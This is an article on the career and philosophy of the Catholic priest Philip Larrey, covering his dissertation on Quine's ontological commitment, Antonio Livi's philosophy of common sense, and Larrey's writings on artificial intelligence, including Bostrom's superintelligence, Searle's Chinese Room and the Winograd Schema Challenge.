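# Father Philip Larrey: from the Pontifical Lateran University to Boston College

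## Priestly training and first teaching posts, 1984–2002

Philip Larrey is an American Catholic priest and philosopher who taught logic and the philosophy of knowledge in Rome for about twenty years and now teaches at Boston College. People outside philosophy mostly ask about him because of artificial intelligence. He has brought technology executives to meet Pope Francis, including former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, and the Catholic magazine Angelus ranked him among the Church's foremost experts on the subject. But he trained in metaphysics and logic, mostly within the Church's university system, which has its own degrees and academic ranks.

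### Church degrees and academic ranks

A pontifical university is one that the Holy See, the central government of the Catholic Church, has established or approved. The whole Church recognises its degrees. Rome has several pontifical universities. The most important for Larrey's career are the Gregorian, which the Jesuits run, and the Lateran, often called the pope's university. The Holy See also oversees individual appointments, including some outside Italy. The Catholic University of America's *Holy See Confirms V. Bradley Lewis as Dean of Philosophy* reports one such approval, for a dean in Washington, under *Veritatis Gaudium*, Pope Francis's law for church universities and faculties. When Larrey was a student, John Paul II's *Sapientia Christiana* of 1979 applied instead.

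Under the 1979 rules, a philosophy student took the bachelor's degree after two years and the licentiate after two more, then wrote a dissertation for the doctorate. The licentiate is roughly equivalent to an American master's degree, but it also qualifies its holder to teach in a seminary. A doctorate qualifies its holder to teach in a university faculty.

Larrey later went through four academic ranks at the Lateran. A newcomer may start as a contract professor, hired for a fixed term, and then become an adjunct. The next two ranks are permanent, and their names can mislead English-speaking readers. Pontifical Athenaeum Regina Apostolorum's *Appointment of Prof. P. Alberto Carrara, L.C.* places extraordinary professor below ordinary professor. An ordinary professor is what Americans call a full professor with tenure, and Larrey's *Curriculum Vitae* defines the term the same way.

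### Studies in Salamanca and Rome

Larrey's first listed qualification is a 1984 diploma in classical languages from the Center for Humanistic Studies in Salamanca, Spain. He recalled in an interview with Thomas and Joseph, *Interview with Vatican AI Expert and Author Fr. Philip Larrey*, that he moved to Rome that year and began to prepare for the priesthood, mostly at the Gregorian University. He earned his bachelor's degree in philosophy there in 1986 and his licentiate in 1988, exactly on the standard timetable.

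Larrey then studied theology, as candidates for the priesthood normally do, and earned a bachelor's degree in sacred theology in 1991 from another Roman institution, Regina Apostolorum. He completed a doctorate in philosophy at the Gregorian in 1994. According to his curriculum vitae, the examiners passed his thesis *summa cum laude*, and it won that year's Robert Bellarmine Prize, which goes to the best thesis in each department.

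### Diocesan priest or Jesuit?

Published descriptions of Larrey differ on whether he is a diocesan priest or a Jesuit. A priest cannot be both at once. A diocesan priest belongs to a diocese and answers to its bishop, while a Jesuit belongs to a religious order, the Society of Jesus, and usually writes S.J. after his name.

Sources differ on whether Larrey is a diocesan priest or a Jesuit. The Acton Institute, an American think tank concerned with religion and economics, describes him as a priest of the Diocese of Rome in two biographies, the undated *Philip Larrey* and *Fr. Philip Larrey, Ph.D*, from its 2021 list of speakers. However, a photo caption in Boston College's *The Catholic Church and AI* (2024) reads "Philip Larrey, SJ", and Gervasini's *DePaul University conference on Pope Leo draws conversation about AI, human dignity*, a news story from May 2026, introduces him as "Jesuit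 Father".

The Jesuit label is very probably a mistake. On the same page as the caption, Larrey tells Boston College that "one could say that I was raised by the Jesuits", citing his years at the Gregorian. That would be an odd thing for a Jesuit to say. Gervasini also calls him an associate professor of theology, whereas Boston College's *BC faculty discuss AI and the responsible exercise of power* (2026) lists him as a professor of the practice in philosophy and as "Fr.", with no S.J. His Boston College faculty page describes him as a Catholic priest, but neither it nor his curriculum vitae names an order. Boston College is a Jesuit university, so a caption writer could easily make that mistake.

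Larrey's schools and employers do not settle the matter, because the Gregorian teaches students from many dioceses and orders, and a priest may study or teach at an institution without joining the order that runs it. The Acton biographies are the best evidence available, but only for about 2021, not for the 1980s and 1990s. Neither his curriculum vitae nor these biographies give the date or place of his ordination, and no reliable public source appears to supply them.

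### The dissertation: what a theory says there is

Larrey wrote his dissertation on "ontological commitment" in the work of Willard Van Orman Quine (1908–2000), a Harvard logician and leading analytic philosopher. Analytic philosophy is a mainly English-language tradition that uses logic and the analysis of language. Woodward (2015), reviewing *A Companion to W.V.O. Quine*, thought few people had done more to shape it after the Second World War.

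Quine took up the old problem of how to tell what a theory requires to exist. People talk about tables, numbers, species, Pegasus and the average family, and they plainly don't mean that all of these exist. In "On What There Is" (1948), Quine proposed rewriting a theory's sentences in modern logic, where "there is" becomes a quantifier, ∃x, read as "there is something, x, such that". The theory's ontological commitments are the things the variable x must be able to stand for if the sentences are to be true. Quine's slogan for this was that to be is to be the value of a variable.

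Take the sentence "there are primes between 10 and 20". Rewritten, it becomes:

∃x (x is prime, and 10 < x < 20)

This sentence is true only if the variable ranges over at least one prime between 10 and 20. The primes in that range are 11, 13, 17 and 19, and they are numbers, so a speaker who asserts the sentence and then says there are no numbers contradicts himself. A single prime would make the sentence true, but anyone who also accepts ordinary arithmetic accepts that all four are primes between 10 and 20, and so must let the variable range over all of them.

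Under the test, using a name does not commit a speaker to the existence of the thing named. "Pegasus does not exist" becomes "there is no x such that x is Pegasus", or, in Quine's version, nothing "pegasizes", so a person can deny that Pegasus exists without first granting it some kind of being. Descriptive words carry no commitment either. "Some dogs are white" is true only if there is a white dog, but it does not require a further thing called whiteness. "Some species can interbreed" is different because the variable ranges over species themselves. A speaker who doubts that species exist over and above the individual animals has to reword the sentence so that it no longer does so.

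The test shows only what a person must accept if he accepts the theory, not that numbers exist. To conclude that numbers exist, or at least the sets that can replace them, Quine further argued that physics requires mathematics and that we have good reason to believe physics. A philosopher who dislikes this conclusion can look for a rewording that avoids numbers, or can deny that arithmetic is literally true, as Hartry Field did in 1980.

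He can also attack the test. William Alston argued in 1958 that if the new sentence means the same as the old one, it carries the same commitments, so the rewording could just as well show that the new sentence has the disputed commitment as that the old one lacks it. Quine replied that he never claimed the two sentences had the same meaning, and that the new one only has to do the job for which the theory needed the old one. That reply seems adequate as far as it goes, though it makes the commitments of ordinary speakers depend on which rewording a philosopher is content with.

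### "Gavagai" and the 2011 book

In the year of his doctorate, Larrey also published an eleven-page article, "The Case for Gavagai", in the Italian journal *Il Cannocchiale*. The title refers to Quine's best-known thought experiment, from *Word and Object* (1960). A linguist is working with people whose language no outsider has translated. A rabbit runs past, and a local speaker says "Gavagai". The linguist guesses that the word means "rabbit" and tests the guess by asking "Gavagai?" on other occasions. People agree whenever a rabbit is in view.

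Whenever a rabbit is in view, so are a brief stage in the rabbit's life and a set of attached rabbit parts. "Gavagai" might apply to any of these, and the pattern of agreement would be the same. Pointing does not help, because whoever points at a rabbit also points at its parts and its present stage. The linguist could try to count them by asking whether this gavagai is the same one as that, but he would need the local word for "same", and he has had to guess at that word too. A translator who prefers rabbit parts can keep his version consistent by reading the supposed word for "same" as "belongs to the same animal as". Quine concluded that no evidence of behaviour fixes what the word refers to, and that no further fact beyond that evidence does either.

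Gareth Evans gave an influential answer in 1975, arguing that the ways speakers combine words narrow the possible translations. If "gavagai" applied to rabbit parts, people should agree to "white gavagai" when they see a brown rabbit with one white foot. If they refuse, the word seems to apply to whole rabbits. A defender of Quine can compensate by translating "white" as, say, "part of a white animal". The question is whether such repairs are real rivals to the simple translation or only adjustments that anyone patient enough can always make. Evans thought a theory of meaning should explain how speakers are able to use their words as they do, and the repaired translations look much worse by that standard.

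The thought experiment is directly relevant to the subject of Larrey's dissertation. Quine's test is to look at what the variables range over. If reference is as loose as the rabbit case suggests, this has no single answer, because it depends on how we choose to interpret the language. The problem extends even to prime numbers. Mathematicians can define each number as the set of all smaller numbers, or as the set whose only member is the number just before it. The number 11 is a different set under each definition, and so is 13, but under both it remains true that there are primes between 10 and 20. Quine accepted this and called it ontological relativity. Anyone making a full study of ontological commitment in his writings has to consider whether the original test is still very informative.

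Larrey returned to the subject seventeen years later with *Quine's Quest for Ontology* (2011), published by the Lateran's press. Its record on PhilArchive, an online philosophy archive, has no abstract, and public sources do not show how much of the book is new and how much is revised from the dissertation.

Interest in the topic had grown in the meantime. *Quine's metametaphysics*, a study of Quine's influence on the field, connects the recent wave of work on the methods of ontology with the 2009 collection *Metametaphysics* and, before that, with Peter van Inwagen's 1998 paper "Meta-ontology", which set out to state Quine's method. Larrey's dissertation is four years older than van Inwagen's paper, so he chose the subject before it became fashionable again, though this does not show that his work contributed to the revival.

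### First posts in Rome and Denver

Larrey told Thomas and Joseph that he began to teach immediately after his doctorate, which is dated 1994. But his curriculum vitae lists him as an assistant professor at Regina Apostolorum in 1992–93, teaching a course on the history of modern philosophy. In 1993 he became full professor of metaphysics and dean of philosophy there, and he held both posts until 1998. It is surprising that a church faculty made these appointments before he had the doctorate. He may have finished the work some time before 1994, since pontifical universities generally require a candidate to publish at least the main part of the dissertation before they confer the degree.

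Larrey's main course was "Philosophy of Being", the traditional name for metaphysics in Catholic faculties, which he taught in each of the five academic years. He also lists seminars on method, a seminar on key texts from Descartes to Kant, and three rounds of a licentiate seminar on *The Acting Person*, the main philosophical work of Karol Wojtyła, who was by then Pope John Paul II. Little of this teaching concerned Quine, and the only course listed on analytic philosophy was an optional one in 1994.

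In 1996 Larrey also taught metaphysics at the Rome campus of the University of Dallas and directed a course in epistemology for professors at a university centre in Madrid. In July 1997 he taught an intensive course at a seminary in Taiwan. His publications from these years include a second technical piece in *Il Cannocchiale*, on the truth predicate (1996), and an article on method in the dialogue between science and philosophy (1998).

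After an academic year for which his curriculum vitae lists no courses, Larrey began teaching at St. John Vianney Theological Seminary in Denver in 1999. He was an adjunct for the first year and full professor of metaphysics from 2000 to 2002. He again taught mainly metaphysics, but added the philosophy of knowledge (from 2000), logic (2000) and the philosophy of science (2001). He also lectured for the Archdiocese of Denver on "God and Schrödinger's Cat", about faith and science after quantum physics.

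Logic and the philosophy of knowledge, the subjects of his later chair at the Lateran, first appear among his regular courses in Denver, not Rome. This is slightly at odds with his statement to Thomas and Joseph that a course he was teaching in the early 1990s on the nature of human thought had started his interest in artificial intelligence. His curriculum vitae lists no course of that title in those years, though one of the seminars may have covered the subject. He dated his move to the Lateran to 2002, but his first contract there, a three-year one, began in 2003.

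## Teaching logic and the philosophy of knowledge at the Lateran, 2003–2023

The Pontifical Lateran University dates from 1773 and stands beside the Basilica of St John Lateran, the cathedral of Rome. The pope is the bishop of Rome, but a cardinal vicar runs the diocese for him day to day and is also the university's grand chancellor, its highest authority. John Paul II (1987), visiting for the fiftieth anniversary of the university's present seat, said Pius XI had wanted both the site and the name "Lateran" to express the university's special bond with the Church of Rome.

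Matters India, a Catholic news site, reported in 2018 that the Lateran had about 3,000 students from 100 countries. They included seminarians, priests, nuns and lay people, studying theology, philosophy, civil law and canon law. That year Pope Francis appointed the first lay rector, Vincenzo Buonomo.

### From a three-year contract to full professor

Larrey had already been a full professor at Regina Apostolorum and in Denver, but he started again in a junior position at the Lateran. His curriculum vitae lists a three-year contract from 2003, then an adjunct professorship from 2006 with the chair of logic and epistemology. The chair was a teaching responsibility rather than a rank, and he kept it when he became extraordinary professor in 2013 and ordinary professor in 2019.

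Later biographies put his time in the chair at either 15 years or "more than 20". Based on his curriculum vitae, he held it for about 17 years, from 2006 until he left for Boston in January 2024. Fifteen would have been right in 2021, while "more than 20" fits only his whole time at the university.

His first courses at the Lateran dealt more with faith and reason than with logic. From 2004 he ran a seminar on the theory of knowledge in *Fides et Ratio*, John Paul II's 1998 encyclical, which argues that faith and reason need each other and urges philosophers to recover confidence that reason can reach the truth. In 2005 he added a bachelor's course on the rationality of faith and a licentiate course on themes and figures in analytic philosophy. He began teaching the introductory logic course in autumn 2006 and the one on the philosophy of knowledge in 2009, three years after he took the chair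 that covered both. He added a more advanced course on knowledge in 2015.

He also taught for American programmes in Rome. At John Cabot University he lectured on the history of Christianity from 2003 to 2010 and, for one semester, on media ethics. He taught science and religion at the University of California's Rome campus from 2005 to 2011.

### Textbooks and translations

Catholic faculties in Rome have traditionally centered their philosophy teaching on Thomas Aquinas, so a student at the Lateran was likely to know far more about Aquinas than about Quine. Several of Larrey's books address that gap in Italian. *I filosofi analitici e la conoscenza* (2011) covers what analytic philosophers have said about knowledge, and *Lineamenti di filosofia della conoscenza* (2012), written with Alessandro Belli, outlines the philosophy of knowledge.

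His most widely used book is probably the *Manuale di logica* (2009), which he edited with Juan José Sanguineti, a philosopher at the Pontifical University of the Holy Cross in Rome. It had reached a seventh edition by 2022, according to Larrey's curriculum vitae. *Logica I e II* (Acerbi, 2017) lists it among the adopted textbooks for a logic course at Holy Cross. *Appunti del corso di Logica I e II* (Acerbi, 2015) lists the same manual under Sanguineti's name alone and dates it to 1987, so Larrey may mainly have revised an existing text.

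Larrey translated seven books from Italian into English between 2005 and 2012, two of them with a co-translator. They include Giacomo Marramao's *Kairos*, on time, and Gianfranco Basti's textbook on the philosophy of nature and of science. The Davies Group, a small publisher in Colorado, published five of the seven, as well as Larrey's own *Thinking Logically*.

### *Thinking Logically*

Larrey's main attempt in these years to argue for his own position is a short book, *Il pensiero sulla logica*, and its English version, *Thinking Logically*. His curriculum vitae lists them as two books from 2006, but a library catalogue gives the Italian title as another title of *Thinking Logically*, which it dates to 2007 and lists at 107 pages. The publisher's page lists the English version at 274 pages and dates it to September 2001. That date is surely wrong, because the same page describes Larrey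 as teaching at the Lateran, and in 2001 he was still in Denver.

The book discusses four American philosophers: Quine, Donald Davidson, Richard Rorty and Hilary Putnam. Larrey concludes that all knowledge with a valid claim to truth must be rooted in common sense, even after Copernicus, relativity and quantum mechanics. At first sight, these philosophers seem unlikely to support that conclusion. Quine had argued that the evidence leaves open what our words refer to. Rorty wanted philosophers to stop asking whether beliefs match reality and ask instead whether we can justify them to one another. Putnam held for some years that we can say what objects exist only from within some scheme of description.

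Davidson is more helpful to Larrey's case. In "On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme" (1974), he argued against the idea that other people might think so differently from us that we could never translate what they say. Suppose a stranger says the same word whenever it rains. We take it to mean "rain" only because we assume that he notices the weather and is telling the truth about it. If we assumed that most of his beliefs were false, we could not work out what any of his words meant, and we would have no good reason to think he was speaking a language at all. So people who can recognise each other as speakers must share a great many beliefs.

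Larrey wrote two articles on conceptual schemes, in 2003 and 2004. He could use Davidson's argument to establish that there is a large body of shared belief, but not to determine which beliefs belong to it. He could turn to a colleague at the Lateran for that.

### Antonio Livi's philosophy of common sense

Larrey worked closely with the ideas of Antonio Livi (1938–2020), a priest from Prato in Tuscany whom the Vatican's *Antonio Livi* page lists as professor and dean of philosophy at the Lateran. From 2003 to 2005 Larrey was managing editor of *Sensus Communis*, a journal devoted to "alethic logic", Livi's name for his theory of knowledge. "Alethic" comes from the Greek for truth, but English-speaking logicians normally use it for a different subject, the logic of necessity and possibility. Larrey wrote the foreword to the English edition of Livi's *Reasons for Believing* in 2005 and an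 article on that book in 2006, and he edited a volume of essays in Livi's honour in 2009. Livi reviewed Larrey's book on logic in *"Il pensiero della logica", di Philip Larrey* (2007), published in the Lateran's journal, *Aquinas*.

Livi did not use "common sense" for good judgement or popular opinion. He meant a small body of knowledge that every conscious person has from experience, usually without putting it into words. Sanguineti (2005), reviewing *La ricerca della verità*, Livi's textbook, gives its contents as follows:

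- a world of changing things exists;
- I exist in that world and know it;
- other subjects like me exist;
- people deal with one another as free and responsible beings, which is the core of moral experience;
- God exists, as the intelligence behind the order of the universe.

The first version of the theory, from 1990, had only four certainties and no separate entry for other people, according to Vitoria's review in *Bibliografía*. The change matters less than it would for a set of axioms, because Livi regarded the certainties as parts of a single experience. They are also certainties only that something exists, not what it is. Sanguineti (2012), in a review of *Filosofia del senso comune*, explains that a person can be certain that he exists without having any theory of the self. Working out such theories is the job of philosophy. Sanguineti also thinks that the "implicit philosophy" mentioned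 in *Fides et Ratio* is this same knowledge, which would make Larrey's seminar on the encyclical a natural companion to Livi's work.

### Why common sense comes before science

According to Vitoria, Livi put this knowledge before science for two reasons. Each science studies one part or aspect of reality, so scientists must already know that there is a wider reality to select it from. They also need principles that no experiment supplies, such as that a statement and its denial cannot both be true and that events have causes. Livi credited part of this to the philosopher of science Evandro Agazzi. In *The issue of alethic logic*, Livi called Agazzi's work on the limits of each science's subject matter a strong support for his own theory.

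A chemist who measures a sample, for example, assumes that it exists whether or not she looks at it, that she is the same person who took yesterday's reading, and that the colleague who repeats the measurement is an observer like her. If her results seemed to show that there was no sample and no colleague, she could not rely on them, because they depend on both. Science can still correct many common beliefs. Astronomers could show that the sun does not go round the earth because that belief, though common, was never one of Livi's certainties.

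Livi could not prove the certainties from anything more basic, since on his view every premise already depends on them. He argued instead, in a way that goes back to Aristotle, that anyone who denies a certainty relies on it in denying it. For example, the sentence "No other people exist" does not contradict itself, but a philosopher who publishes a book to persuade readers of it acts as if it were false. Sanguineti (1998), reviewing *Il principio di coerenza*, stresses that the conflict is between what the philosopher says and what he does, so formal logic alone will not reveal it.

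Sanguineti applies this method to Quine. He reads Quine's argument about translation as implying that people and cultures cannot really communicate, and replies that anyone who argues for this is trying to communicate it. That seems unfair to Quine. Conversation can go on smoothly under any of the rival translations of "gavagai", so Quine could argue for his view without undermining himself.

### Objections

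One objection is that a belief we cannot do without might still be false. In *Il senso comune e il problema della certezza*, Spinicci (2005), without naming Livi, accepts that our practice of gaining knowledge presupposes certain common-sense beliefs, but denies that our inability to doubt them in ordinary life is enough to make them true. This seems right, and it matters most where Livi wants to use common sense to rule out theories. On Sanguineti's account, a scientific theory that we are not free would be invalid simply because it conflicts with original experience, and nobody would seriously believe it anyway. But a theory can be true even if nobody manages to live by it. It is also much less obvious that a brain scientist's work presupposes free will than that it presupposes brains.

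Other philosophers would allow science to revise much more. Patricia Churchland, for example, expects neuroscience to replace our everyday talk of beliefs and desires. Marsonet, in *Wilfrid Sellars e le due immagini del mondo*, describes the general view that the scientific picture of the world will eventually replace the everyday one. He notes a possible reply, drawing on Quine, that if nobody can say in absolute terms what a scientific theory is about, everyday understanding keeps a kind of priority in method. Graziani takes a middle position in *Senso comune e metodo filosofico*. He starts with a presumption in favor of common sense, so that the burden of proof falls on whoever rejects it, but allows good arguments to overturn that presumption. This would protect most of what Livi wanted to protect, though not his claim that the basic certainties are beyond revision.

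The existence of God is the hardest item on the list to defend. Sanguineti, who largely agrees with Livi, admitted in 1998 that it does not compel the mind as the principle of non-contradiction does. He still thought that people who reject God take on a hidden incoherence that shows itself over a lifetime. Livi's own account makes the difficulty worse, because he held that people come to know God by a natural inference from their experience of the world. The certainties are supposed to be first judgements that presuppose no others, but this inference presupposes that the world exists. An atheist who writes a book relies on the existence of readers, but it is hard to see how he relies in the same way on the existence of God. Davidson's argument does not help either, because two people can share the many beliefs they need for conversation and still disagree about this one.

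Livi accepted that we can be wrong about ordinary matters. A person who says "there is an apple in front of me" may be looking at a fake, and should change his mind when he finds out. Sanguineti (2020), in *La giustificazione del pensiero vero secondo Antonio Livi*, agrees, but rejects Livi's claim that error always comes from the will or the emotions. He says our minds are often not sharp enough to notice that the evidence is poor.

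Sanguineti also tests the theory on a famous problem that he could not find in Livi's published works. In 1963 the American philosopher Edmund Gettier argued that a belief can be true and justified without being knowledge. In Sanguineti's version, someone hands me a bundle of banknotes, nearly all of them forged. I pull one out and judge from its look that it is genuine. By luck, it is. My belief is true and I have a reason for it, but I hardly know that the note is genuine, since I would have said the same about any of the others. Sanguineti answers that the look of a note is not enough evidence when there are so many forgeries about. This is plausible, but it raises a problem for Livi, who described truth in judgement as the thinker's awareness of having adequate justification. I can't tell from the look of the note that my justification is inadequate, because that depends on the rest of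 the bundle.

### Dean of philosophy, 2020

Livi died in April 2020, and in July Larrey became dean, a post Livi had once held. Humanity 2.0 (2020), the foundation that Larrey chairs, announced the appointment in a GlobeNewswire release dated 16 July. A majority of the philosophy department's council had voted for him, and Cardinal Angelo De Donatis, the pope's vicar for Rome and grand chancellor of the university, confirmed him on 3 July. The release says that the vote made Larrey the "front runner", which suggests that the council recommended him and the cardinal made the decision. De Donatis also ran Larrey's diocese, if the Acton Institute is right that Larrey was a priest of the Diocese of Rome.

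The Gregorian appointed a philosophy dean in the same year through a longer process. According to its notice, *Appointments / Dean of the Faculty of Philosophy* (2020), the rector made the three-year appointment after proposals from the faculty council, a written consultation of the permanent professors and confirmation by the Vatican's Congregation for Catholic Education. Humanity 2.0's press release mentions neither Vatican confirmation nor a fixed term for Larrey, though a press release might well leave out such details.

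A dean in a pontifical university leads a faculty's teaching and administration, chairs its council and represents it to the rector. Larrey became dean during the first year of the coronavirus pandemic, when the university expected students back in October with some teaching still online. He also continued to teach. His curriculum vitae lists his earlier courses as continuing under the rank of ordinary professor, and in 2023 it still listed him as dean.

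## The turn to artificial intelligence in his books and papers, 2003–2021

Larrey traces his interest in artificial intelligence to his teaching. He told Boston College that after many years of lecturing on what thought is and how people think, he wanted to examine human thought "through the lens of artificial intelligence".

Boston College also credits him with more than 20 years as an investigator and commentator on AI, which is right if we count from his first publication on the subject. Larrey's curriculum vitae lists a twenty-page article from 2003 on "spiritual machines", a phrase that the American inventor Ray Kurzweil had made famous with *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999). Larrey then published on truth, conceptual schemes, intelligent design and Livi's philosophy. His next title on digital technology dates from 2014, and AI became his main subject around that time.

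### Two books of conversations

*Futuro ignoto* ("Unknown Future"; IF Press, Rome, 2014) is a book of interviews about how the digital age is affecting society. In *Big Data*, an extract from his next book, Larrey says he began interviewing prominent people after reading *The New Digital Age* (2013), by Eric Schmidt and Jared Cohen of Google. Their book is mostly about states, politics and the internet, so his popular writing had a different starting point from his classroom question about thought.

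*Connected World* followed in March 2017, published by Penguin. The publisher's description opens with driverless cars, drone deliveries and autonomous weapons, then raises the question of what comes next for business and society. Boston College dates the book to 2018, perhaps confusing it with *Dove inizia il futuro*, which Mondadori published in Milan that year. The Mondadori book seems to be the Italian edition of *Connected World*, though Larrey's curriculum vitae lists it as a separate book.

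The interviewees include Schmidt and Cohen, the heads of two advertising groups, a former software developer for the US National Security Agency and a retired Alitalia pilot. The interviews share no single thesis, but some anticipate Larrey's later arguments. According to a summary on the website Principus, the philosopher Johan Siebers told him that machines might simulate meaning but that no set of operations could exhaust it. Franco Stefani, who builds automated factories, said machines could do hard work but could not replace human willpower. Anders Sandberg of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute made a different point, that Kant would probably deny that machines are moral agents but that they could still be dangerous.

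Larrey's interview with Schmidt is gentler than Penguin Random House suggests when it says that he challenges industry leaders "with candour". Schmidt says Google's use of AI is still "tactical", that it is not yet eliminating jobs, and that questions about whether machines have souls belong to science fiction. Larrey asks whether such questions might come up later, and Schmidt replies, "You never say never." When Schmidt argues that governments' data worry him more than companies' data, because companies have strong reasons to guard theirs, Larrey moves on to telephone numbers. He presses harder about a drunken teenager whose video ends up online, asking whether Schmidt will just leave it at "it's not fair". Schmidt admits he does not know how to fix the problem.

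Most of the published comment on the book came from people close to it. Vatican Radio (2017), which described Larrey as a priest of the Rome diocese, reported on the launch, held at its own headquarters. Cardinal George Pell, then head of the Vatican's economic ministry, introduced the book and supplied a line of praise for Penguin's British site. Chris Altieri, a Vatican Radio journalist, told the audience that the most important thing about the book was "its existence", because readers could hear powerful people think out loud. That describes its value fairly, though Altieri is one of the people interviewed in it. Larrey's curriculum vitae also cites a review in Singapore's *Straits Times*.

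### Three forms of superintelligence

Larrey made a more careful argument in a chapter of an academic volume from the same year, *Would Super-Human Machine Intelligence Really Be Super-Human?* (Larrey, 2017). He holds that machine intelligence will always differ in nature from human intelligence but will exceed it in significant ways. He seems to have written much of the chapter in 2015, since he calls an article from January of that year "quite recent".

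He takes his framework from *Superintelligence* (2014) by the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom. Bostrom defines superintelligence as an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in nearly all domains, and he distinguishes three forms of it.

The first is speed. Bostrom imagines a complete computer copy of a human brain that runs much faster than the original. At ten thousand times human speed, it could read a book in seconds and write a doctoral thesis in an afternoon. At a million times, it could do a thousand years of intellectual work in a working day. Larrey replies that speed helps only if the computer is already thinking. Computers have long been able to store a text quickly, but if "reading" means understanding the text, a faster processor may only simulate understanding sooner. He adds that nobody yet knows how the brain produces intelligence, so nobody can be sure that a copy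 of it would be intelligent.

Bostrom's second form of superintelligence is collective, consisting of a large number of smaller intellects whose combined performance far exceeds that of any existing system. Larrey sees little new in principle here, but doubts that machines built on different platforms would communicate well. His example, quantum computing, is weak because a quantum computer takes its instructions from an ordinary computer and returns its results as ordinary bits. He also discusses Bostrom's remark that a society with more collective intelligence is not necessarily wiser or better off.

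The third form is quality, a mind at least as fast as ours and vastly smarter. Bostrom notes that the brains of elephants and whales may have more raw computing power than ours, yet these animals cannot use complex language as we can. A machine with another ability that is as useful as language, but that we lack, would surpass us roughly as we surpass them. Larrey says it is unclear what such an ability would be, but concedes that a sufficiently powerful computer "just may be able to come up with" it. He also quotes the AI researcher Ben Goertzel on how well a machine might improve its own algorithms.

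This concession grants most of what Bostrom's argument requires. He defines superintelligence by performance, and his warnings depend on what machines can do. If a machine writes a thesis that advances its field, others can use or misuse the results whether or not the machine understood them. Larrey partly sees this, since he quotes Bostrom's observation that a system can extract information from text and draw inferences without understanding as humans do. His real disagreement with Bostrom is about what to call such a system, and Sandberg's remark about Kant applies to that disagreement.

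### The Chinese Room and its critics

Larrey relies on John Searle, the Berkeley philosopher who published the Chinese Room argument in 1980, to distinguish understanding from simulating it. In the argument, a man who knows no Chinese sits in a room while people outside pass in questions written in Chinese. He looks up the characters in rule-books to find which characters to write in reply. His answers are so good that the people outside take him for a Chinese speaker, though he understands none of the Chinese. Searle says that a computer running a program is in the same position because it handles symbols by their shape, and rules about shape do not supply meaning. He points out that a computer can also simulate digestion without digesting anything.

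The best-known objection is the "systems reply", which holds that the whole system of man, rule-books and paper understands Chinese. The man is only one part of that system, and nobody claims that a single part of a Chinese speaker's brain understands Chinese either. Searle answered that the man could memorise the rules and do all the work in his head, without the room. He would then contain the whole system, and he still would not know what any of the characters mean.

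Defenders of the systems reply say that memorising the rules only moves the system inside the man's head. If he is asked in English whether he likes tea, he answers for himself. If he is asked in Chinese, the rules produce an answer that may be quite different, with its own consistent opinions and memories. He can't report what the Chinese answers mean, but it does not follow that nothing in him understands them. Searle thought it absurd to find a second mind in a man who has memorised some rules. The idea is strange, but so is a man who can memorise enough rules to hold any conversation in Chinese, and our sense of what is absurd may not be reliable in such a case. But the systems reply shows only that the man's ignorance leaves the question open, not that the system understands.

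Larrey quotes Searle's verdict that the whole "system" understands nothing, but does not explain the objection Searle was answering. The omission matters because Bostrom's first example is a copied brain, which is much less like a rule-book. Searle also had a version of his argument for that case, in which the man opens and closes valves in a network of water pipes that reproduces the firing of a Chinese speaker's nerve cells. He thought it obvious that neither the man nor the pipes understand Chinese. But Chinese speakers understand the language even though none of their individual nerve cells do.

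The systems reply rests on functionalism, the view that a mental state is whatever plays a certain role in a system, so that silicon could in principle play it as well as brain tissue. Larrey sets this view aside in a parenthesis, saying that Hilary Putnam once held it and then gave it up, "as have almost all philosophers". That last claim is wrong. In a large 2020 survey of professional philosophers, about a third of those who answered the question on consciousness accepted or leaned toward functionalism, more than chose any other theory listed. The question covered a broader view than the comparison of mind and software that Larrey meant, and only 23% of the philosophers invited completed the survey. Even so, functionalism is the leading rival to his position, and the chapter needed an argument against it.

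### Aquinas on the intellect

Searle's argument alone can't show that machines will always differ in nature from us. He believed that the brain causes consciousness, as the stomach causes digestion, and he allowed that an artificial machine could be conscious if it duplicated the brain's causal powers. He denied only that running a program is enough to make a machine conscious.

Larrey goes further by quoting a passage from the *Summa Theologiae* in which Thomas Aquinas says that the intellect has an activity in which the body takes no part. Since only something that exists in its own right can act on its own, Aquinas concludes that the human soul is incorporeal and exists in its own right. On this view, the brain houses consciousness, but the soul is its source. Larrey presents this as one long-standing tradition and says the question is still open, which is more cautious than his claim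 that machine intelligence will always be different.

The argument depends on its first premise, and the quotation leaves out Aquinas's reason for it. He argued that the intellect can know every kind of body, and that it could not if it were itself a body with its own nature, just as a sick man whose tongue is coated with something bitter can't taste sweetness. The analogy is doubtful. A thermometer has its own temperature and still measures other temperatures, and nothing obvious prevents a brain from representing other bodies, including other brains.

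Larrey's view of animals raises a further difficulty. He says that people can understand because they are conscious and self-aware, but he also accepts that dogs, cats and birds are conscious and that their souls cannot exist without their bodies. On his account, then, something wholly dependent on matter can be conscious. He would have to rule out conscious machines on the ground that they are not alive, and he would still need Aquinas's premise to rule out machines that understand.

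### Common sense and the trophy

Larrey's other main example of what machines lack is common sense. He first cites a 1959 paper by John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI, which says that a program has common sense if it can work out for itself a wide range of immediate consequences from what it knows and what it is told. He then cites Livi, for whom common sense was a handful of basic certainties, such as that the world exists. These ideas differ, since a machine could know everything about how objects fit into containers without having any view on whether there is an external world. Larrey also says that common sense is "hardwired" and does not come from experience, but his example is that one should not stand in front of a speeding train, which people have to learn.

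His test case is a question from the Winograd Schema Challenge, which the Canadian computer scientist Hector Levesque proposed as a replacement for the Turing test:

*The trophy would not fit in the brown suitcase because it was too big. What was too big?*

The answer is the trophy. If we change "big" to "small", the answer becomes the suitcase. The grammar is the same in both versions, so grammar alone can't determine what "it" refers to. A program that always picks the nearest noun chooses "the suitcase" both times and is right only once, which is no better than chance. People answer without effort because they know that a thing fails to fit when it is too large or its container is too small.

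Larrey wrote that organisers held the Winograd contest every two years and that nobody had won. But they ran it only once, in 2016, as *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (Kocijan, Davis and colleagues, 2022) recounts. Six programs entered, and the best answered 58% of 60 pronoun questions correctly. Language models effectively ended the challenge in 2019. One reached 72.5% on the standard set of 273 sentences in May, and another reached 90.1% in November, against about 95% for people.

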